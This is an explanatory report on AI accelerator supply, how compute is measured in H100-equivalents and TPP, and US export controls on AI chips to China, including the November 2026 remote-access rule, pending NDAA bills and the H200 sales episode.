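# AI chip supply, chip replacement and the governance of computing power

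## AI chips, how computing power is counted, and how the stock builds up

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the many simultaneous multiplications and additions that AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies need large numbers of these chips to build and run AI systems, and only a few firms can make them. Computing power, or compute, therefore depends on a physical good that officials can in principle count, ban or track, and governments have begun to do so. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with several changes of direction, and some governments attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

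### What the chips do

GPUs were first built to draw images on a screen, which requires doing the same calculation for many points at once. Neural networks require similar work. A neural network stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, called parameters, in large tables, and it turns an input into an output by multiplying the input by one table after another. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia adapted its chips to this work. From 2017, Nvidia added units called Tensor Cores. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 tables and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add operations per tick of the chip's clock.

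One chip is still far too little to run or train a large AI model. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Time is the bigger problem in training, because a run that keeps 25,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip more than 6,000 years. Leading projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI.

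Chips working on the same model constantly exchange intermediate results, so operators connect them with fast links, first within a rack (Nvidia's current design holds 72 chips) and then across a building. The largest single site in September 2024, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and of 200,000 five months later. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

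AI developers use these chips for training, inference and research experiments. Training sets a model's parameters, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Research experiments are trial runs, most of them much smaller than the final training run, that help a developer choose a design or data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to inference and the rest to research and training. Within research and development, the final training run is the smaller part of the spending, at least at MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers whose stock-market listings gave Epoch AI new evidence. Because the same accelerator can serve all of these uses, a government that counts chips can learn how much capacity exists but not how its owner uses it.

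### FLOP, H100e and TPP

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while the total computation used in a training run is measured in FLOP. A speed figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Over the past decade, developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

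Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* converts chips of different makes into H100-equivalents (H100e) so that they can be added together. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Older or deliberately weakened chips each count as much less than one H100e. Most of the rates below are derived from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of January 2026, which list both units sold and their H100e.

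| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 (weakened version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |

American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000. If the same chip performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, its TPP is still 8,000, so it doesn't matter which precision the seller quotes. Epoch AI notes that, for the same reason, using TPP instead of H100e rarely changes how two chips compare.

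Both measures rest on specification sheets, which leave out a good deal. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, yet it counts as exactly one H100e. Memory matters most in inference. A machine running Llama 3 70B for one user must read all 140 gigabytes of parameters for each word or word-piece it writes. To write 70 a second, it must read close to 10,000 gigabytes a second, and it does very little arithmetic on each number. Operators partly get around this by serving many users at once. Memory limits training less, because the chips process a great deal of text each time they read the parameters, so Epoch AI considers H100e conversions most accurate for training.

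Chips' computing speed has grown faster than their memory. Among Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over the long run, counting operations therefore overstates how much newer chips have improved on tasks limited by memory. But in November 2026 Epoch AI reported in *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, that capacity for agentic inference (long tasks of many steps that a model does on its own) had grown 4.6-fold over the latest year, more than the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. The agentic inference figure is based on a new index that includes memory and the links between chips.

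H100e counts also leave out utilisation. If two companies each own a million H100e, but one runs its chips at 45% of peak speed and the other at 15%, the first gets three times as much work done with the same count. H100e is good enough for comparing years or countries that differ several times over, but it is a poor guide to which of two similar fleets is stronger.

### From design to data centre

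Production starts with design. The main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and they take a year or longer to design a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU chips, and Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with the factory.

The factory needs lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Fabrication, on silicon discs 30 centimetres across, is almost as concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, Google's, Amazon's and AMD's. It makes most of them in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona, Japan and Germany.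 The exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls limited its access to TSMC. That chain supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor, whose arithmetic units would be idle without it. It is the most expensive component of the chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM and ship it to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. Epoch AI describes HBM as perhaps the tightest constraint on output in late 2025.

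Finished accelerators are then built into servers. Nvidia sells some complete servers, while firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the others. With its extra parts, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. The servers then go into a data centre, which provides power, cooling and networking and draws roughly twice as much electricity as the chips inside it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they rent some of it to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

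Export controls apply to several of these stages, not only the last. The United States and some of its allies also restrict sales to China of chip-making machines, HBM and the processor dies that go into accelerators.

### The stock and how it changes

Most arguments about chips and policy turn on the installed stock, meaning all the accelerators in service at a given time. A sales figure describes only what came on top. The two fit together in a simple identity:

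Next year's stock = this year's stock + deliveries − retirements

All the terms have to be in the same unit. H100-equivalents (H100e) work better than a count of chips because retiring an A100 removes about a third as much computing power as a new H100 adds.

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By coincidence, the number of individual chips was also about 20 million. The H100e total had tripled within the year, which implies a stock of between 6 and 7 million at the start of 2025 and deliveries of about 13 million during the year. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI calculated that an earlier total of more than 15 million H100e would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City, before any overhead for servers and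 buildings.

Nobody publishes these totals, so Epoch AI estimates them. For Nvidia, it takes the revenue from AI computing that the company reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, up to October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is a little high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell. For Google, Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what a TPU costs to make. Its Amazon figures rely on a single company disclosure and some indirect evidence, and its Huawei figures rely on outside analysts.

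Most of the database's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. Applied to the world total, that would give a range of 13 to 30 million H100e. The true range is probably narrower, because Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the compute and has the best records, and because errors for different designers partly cancel.

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late that year it said weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the data-centre operator has received anything. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. The assumed lag therefore changes the estimate by 25% or more, which matters to anyone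 who wants to set a limit on operating compute.

The stock is much larger now. Voronoi's graphic *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, the first three quarters of 2026 added a projected 22 million H100e or so, bringing the total sold to roughly 42 million by the end of September. Google's TPU shipments did keep to the trend, reaching 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about double the figure three quarters earlier.

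Retirements have had little effect on the total stock so far, and Epoch AI does not subtract them. Its quarterly estimates, which do not fully cover 2022 and 2023, show sales of about 1.6 million H100e in those two years. If all of those chips had been retired by the end of 2025, the total would have been 8% lower. If growth were slower, the same service life would mean that a larger share of the stock retired each year.

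The identity also holds for a single country, with deliveries then including chips made at home, imported legally and smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Location alone does not determine who benefits, because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many large systems are open to remote access, so a developer in one country can rent chips in another.

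There are four competing views on what governments should do about AI chips. Some people want the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips from rival states, above all China. Others would sell American chips widely, so that the rest of the world builds on American hardware instead of Chinese. A third group wants an international agreement under which states count and cap chips, whoever owns them. A fourth expects control of chips to matter less over time, whatever the rules are. These groups have different aims, but much of their disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly the makers of chips, memory and packaging can expand, how many years an accelerator stays in use, and how tightly chip supply limits training, inference and research. Withholding chips fails if China can still make, smuggle or rent enough compute, and a cap requires some means of locating chips, metering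 them or switching them off. All of these policies also depend on how soon rules about new deliveries change the total stock of installed chips.

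## The case for keeping advanced chips from rival states

Supporters of export controls argue that computing power has military and cyber uses, that the supply chain runs through the United States and allied countries, and that a rival that cannot buy each new generation of chips falls further behind. They want to deny China both advanced chips and the machines that make them. The view has backers in both American parties. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren jointly sponsor one of the three bills now close to passing Congress. In a July statement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks described AI as a race with the Chinese Communist Party and said "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority".

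### The argument

FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a June letter to the leaders of Congress, makes the case at greatest length. The signatories include Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, and fellows of the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. They list compute, energy, talent, data and diffusion (the spread of AI into use) as the ingredients of AI strength and call compute the foundation, because without the most advanced chips "no one can build or deploy frontier AI systems". They add that China's armed forces want AI for drone warfare, psychological operations and countering missile defences, and that restricted American chips have already been found in Chinese military systems.

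The military argument is stronger for uses that need many chips. A drone unit or a propaganda office may need only a few hundred, and no export rule can reliably keep so few out of a large country. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, which are much harder to obtain unnoticed. The controls therefore make most sense if the main danger comes from the most capable models, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development.

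The supply chain gives the United States unusual leverage, but several key companies in it, such as ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix, are foreign, so American law has to apply abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American software, technology or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover a product even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

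Supporters argue that a rival denied advanced chips falls further behind each year. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, a buyer limited to the same model for three years would need about four of those chips to match one of the newest, along with more electricity, buildings and networking. But the gap widens only if the rival's own chips improve more slowly. If Chinese chips improved at the same rate, China would stay a fixed number of years behind, which is why supporters also want to restrict chip-making machines.

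The June letter concludes that the United States should not sell China any high-end chip that Chinese companies cannot make themselves, and that it should treat chip exports like arms sales, which Congress can review.

### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules. Most of them require a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse, so the same rule can be strict or lenient depending on who runs the office.

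The first rules came in October 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted certain advanced chips, transactions for supercomputers and dealings with certain companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to special restrictions. It also placed new controls on chip-making. The chip limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia got under it by slowing those links in the A800 and H800, which it made for China.

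BIS closed that gap a year later, in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS dropped the test of link speed and adopted performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Designers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the links or by splitting the same computing power among many small chips. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, and added more chip-making machines to the controls. The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, was to limit China's access to technology for modernising its military.

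The 2023 rule also covered exports to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether that included chips that a Chinese company rented over a network in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Many companies assumed it did not, and the meaning of the phrase became important in 2026.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools, and added 140 entries to the Entity List. In January 2025, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries, which fabricate chips that others design, and for the companies that package and test those chips.

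The same month, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of the series. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. Many other countries would have received chips up to a national cap. Any single recipient could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Most of it was to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule and announced that month that it would not do so.

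A January 2026 rule loosened the policy by letting Nvidia apply to sell its H200 to China, with applications reviewed case by case (see the next section). The signatories of the June letter had this rule in mind when they complained that the controls had weakened over the past year. In May, BIS issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. The existing rules already required a licence for a sale to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese firm could not avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

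### The November 2026 rule

By 2026, a Chinese company could not freely buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent them abroad. BIS responded with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment on it. BIS said the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign of disagreement within the government.

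**Data centres.** An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The companies in question are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,830:

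12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. With that many chips, the three-month run on 25,000 chips mentioned earlier would take more than eight years. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule exempted more than twice as much. However, the Diffusion Rule counted chips shipped to one recipient in a year, while the new rule counts only the capacity that a data centre provides to Chinese and other covered companies.

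BIS anticipated several ways around the limit. It still applies if a customer splits the capacity among linked sites that share work, or rents through a middleman. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the duty also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. A Chinese firm could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites if it was not the main user of any of them. That would be useful for inference and experiments, but awkward for one large training run.

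The rule also applies to chips already installed. Moving a chip within a foreign country has long counted as a "transfer (in-country)", and BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as such a transfer, even if the chip does not move. A data centre that starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese firms therefore needs a licence, regardless of who imported the chips. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one if they want to continue.

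Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre's operator will not or cannot tell them, BIS presumes that the exporters know of a prohibited use. BIS made one exception, for chips that only run commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images or software.

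BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that recipients with an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must report each shipment to BIS monthly, including the product, quantity and total processing performance. A separate licence requirement covers chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals in which all the parties are on a pre-approved list. For most other countries, the rule formally loosens controls because it rescinds the Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement.

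A Chinese designer that cannot buy an Nvidia chip could try to have a foreign foundry make its own design. To prevent this, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. The usual checks no longer overcome this presumption for designers from China, other restricted countries or the five countries above. Foundries and packagers need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption.

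The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says the 2023 words "for an entity" always covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's compute, and it has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this makes the ban retroactive and will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

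### The three bills

BIS can withdraw the rules it writes, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. Supporters of the controls therefore want Congress to put them into law through three bills, which they hope to attach to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

The **AI Overwatch Act** would restrict sales of finished chips. The House text, which committee chairman Brian Mast offered in June as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have banned the sale of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more to China and four other named countries. The H100 and H200 are below that limit, at about 15,830, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are above it. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit would have been 4,800, so a new chip designed for China could have had at most about 30% of an H100's speed. BIS could have licensed slower or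 older chips only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and certifying, among other things, that the sale would not help China's military or reduce America's lead in total installed computing power.

Congress could stop a sale during those 30 days by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto it, so the notice period would more often give Congress information and time to object than let it block a sale. The final version is narrower in one respect, because it bans Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, while Mast's text set no end date. It also includes provisions against remote access, which could strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

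U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is a bill aimed at smuggling. As introduced, it would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export. The version now in the defence package would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. A later section explains how such checks work.

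The MATCH Act covers chip-making machines. It would require officials to identify the most important machines and factories within 60 days of enactment. Allies would have 150 days to match American controls, after which the United States would apply its own to foreign toolmakers through the foreign direct product rule. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names five Chinese companies whose factories would all be covered: Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. McGuire called the bill "critical to protecting U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking" in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

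The AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act all passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee easily, by votes of 42–2, 42–0 and 36–8 respectively, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports them. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bills. By November, the White House had added the remote-access provisions to the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

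On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to include all three in the final defence package. For them to become law, both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The year before, Nvidia had helped get a related measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's package.

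### Objections and replies

One objection is that much of the cost falls on allies. China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan MATCH Act to Tighten Semiconductor Equipment Exports*, and ASML has told investors to expect about a fifth in 2026. If ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron defied the MATCH Act, the United States could cut them off from American technology, fine them or seize assets, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Using the foreign direct product rule this way also gives toolmakers a reason to replace American components over time, which would weaken the rule.

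Supporters reply that the problem is allies' looser controls. American toolmakers have lost sales in China that foreign competitors could still make, and Chinese factories have received the equipment anyway. The Senate text of the MATCH Act describes the best path as a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives for allies. Lawmakers also replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a rule that would require toolmakers to get permission. These changes reduce the burden on allies, but they would still negotiate under pressure because Washington would act alone if they did not agree within 150 days.

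China can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of memory and chip-making tools, China banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in some semiconductors and other electronics. The June letter does not mention retaliation. A possible reply is that losing the lead in AI would be worse than a trade dispute. That depends on how large the lead is and how much of it the controls produce, and the letter estimates neither.

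The most serious objection is that denying China advanced chips helps Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which gains revenue, customers and engineers writing software for its chips. Supporters answer that Beijing wants its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia can sell there, and that money alone cannot replace the machines China cannot buy. By their account, the ban on EUV machines has kept China from making cutting-edge chips, while access to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines has let Huawei design capable but less efficient chips. They therefore pair chip controls with the MATCH Act. Without limits on machines, a ban on chips could leave the Chinese market to Huawei.

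Congress has not settled the question either. Mast's version of the AI Overwatch Act would order the government to determine whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American designs, and what it could achieve in AI with only chips and tools made at home. Huawei's share of world output was still small in 2025, so the controls had not yet produced a substitute on anything like Nvidia's scale. Its small share doesn't show how quickly China could expand, or how much of China's effort is due to the controls.

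## The case for selling American chips widely

Opponents of a ban believe it hands Huawei a market it could not win in open competition. Nvidia is the most prominent opponent, and parts of the Trump administration have agreed. This camp would license older chips for sale in China and sell to almost everyone else with few restrictions. Nvidia once asked to sell China its Blackwell chips too, but the administration never agreed. In a December 2026 statement to senators, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that national security requires some limits on sales but argued that, within those limits, America is stronger when its companies compete (quoted in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

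### Dependence, revenue and Huawei's home market

The main argument for selling widely is that customers come to depend on American chips. Most developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's software platform. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest the code that controls the chip, retrain its engineers and use less mature tools for a while. As long as it can buy from Nvidia, it has little reason to switch, and every new program its engineers write for CUDA makes switching later harder. A ban forces the company to switch, and afterwards Nvidia would have to persuade it to switch back.

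Supporters expect this dependence to give the United States influence over technical standards and the ability to threaten to cut off supply. The threat is hard to use more than once, because customers who lose their supply, and others who fear losing theirs, will look for other suppliers. But this kind of dependence has existed. Huang says Nvidia once held about 95% of China's AI chip market, which is a large part of why the 2022 controls hurt.

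The second argument is that foreign sales pay for the next generation of chips. Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many the company sells, so a larger market leaves more money for research. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group, warned in 2023 that overly broad, unilateral controls could make its members less competitive. Nvidia, at least, does not lack money for research. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported $5.8 billion of operating expenses, which include research, and $36 billion of operating income. It had also returned $37 billion to shareholders in nine months. Losing Chinese revenue might do more harm to a smaller designer, or to Nvidia in a slump.

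The argument that a ban helps Huawei is stronger. Huang has estimated that the Chinese AI market at stake is worth $50 billion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that China will need many years to build its own chip industry and would get a big boost from American chips in the meantime. Even so, Huawei may improve faster with more customers, regardless of how much Beijing spends on it.

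The argument depends heavily on whether Huawei could make and sell more chips if Nvidia sold fewer in China. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales don't reduce its revenue and only add to China's computing power. A later section covers how many chips Huawei can make.

Selling chips to China also conflicts with staying ahead of it, because a chip good enough to keep a developer from choosing Huawei can also train a strong model. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

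### The satellite precedent

Critics of chip controls often cite the case of American satellite makers. In 1998, after investigations into whether two American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's list of munitions. The stricter rules also applied to sales to allies and to foreign satellites with American parts. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by building satellites that had no controlled parts and could therefore be launched on Chinese rockets. American companies lost market share, and in a law signed in January 2013, Congress allowed most commercial communications satellites to return to the Commerce Department's rules. Demand for satellites also slumped after the telecoms boom, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the 1998 law caused.

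The comparison holds best for foreign suppliers, such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, that could replace American components over time. It also fits the new licence requirements for Southeast Asia, because they cover non-Chinese buyers who might turn to another supplier.

The satellite comparison is weaker for Nvidia's sales to China. European companies could already build satellites about as good as the American ones, while Huawei has no access to the factories that make Nvidia's best chips. Satellite makers also competed for a few dozen large orders a year, so losing several was serious. If Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, it can sell it to someone else. The satellite case shows that controls can drive away an industry's customers, but this depends on a rival having a comparable product and the capacity to supply it.

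### The January 2026 rule

The administration adopted part of Nvidia's argument in December 2025, when Trump announced that the company could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Officials had reportedly concluded that selling the H200 but withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence while preserving the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

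The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The bureau had previously reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. The change applies only to users inside China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

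An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- It must show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that no factory capacity will shift from chips for American users to chips for China.
- The amount it sends to China and Macau, measured in TPP, cannot exceed half of what it has shipped of the same product to users in the United States. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers can receive half a million.
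- It must report how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not use the chips, even over a network.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

The laboratory can check a chip's speed but not how its owner uses it a year later. BIS depends largely on the buyer's own screening for that. The supply condition also has a weak point because the rule allows for "normal lead times". If American customers routinely wait a year for a chip, a seller could argue that a year's wait is normal and doesn't count as a delay.

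The case-by-case policy applies only to chips exported from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the US before it can go to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff on entry. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but an import tariff collects much the same money. The tariff covers two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, one that fits the H200 and one that fits the MI325X (Mondaq, 2026). Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses are exempt.

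### Few H200s reached China

Nvidia initially planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China from existing stock by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing hesitated to let them buy. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference.

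By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries. In 2025, Beijing had similarly told companies to stop buying Nvidia's weaker H20, leaving about 700,000 idle. Together, the H200s in Hong Kong have nearly six times the computing power of those H20s.

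On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China. The announcement came a day after the government published its remote-access rule, and during the 11 days Huang was out of his job after a scandal over a relationship with a woman under investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence. Licensed Hopper sales to China were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $12 billion, so that figure cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have recorded those sales earlier, or not at all.

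*Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already said that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. The episode is a serious problem for the dependence argument, which assumes that Chinese companies will choose the better chip. They apparently would, but their government can let in enough American chips to help with training and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

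Nvidia's supporters can answer that the trial came too late. After three years of American controls, Beijing had good reason to distrust an American supplier, and it might have been less wary if sales had never stopped. The events of 2026 can't rule that out, but they do suggest that allowing sales again will not restore China's earlier dependence.

### Scarcity and the GAIN AI Act

Another objection is that American companies need the chips themselves. If output is fixed in the short run, a chip that goes to China is one fewer for everyone else. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have three times the computing power that Colossus 1 had in early 2025. Selling a chip that is already in a warehouse takes nothing from American buyers if none of them wants it. But making a new H200 uses factory capacity, memory and packaging that could go into a newer chip. In December 2025, H200s were scarce because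 Nvidia had concentrated on newer models, and the company told Chinese clients that it planned to add H200 capacity.

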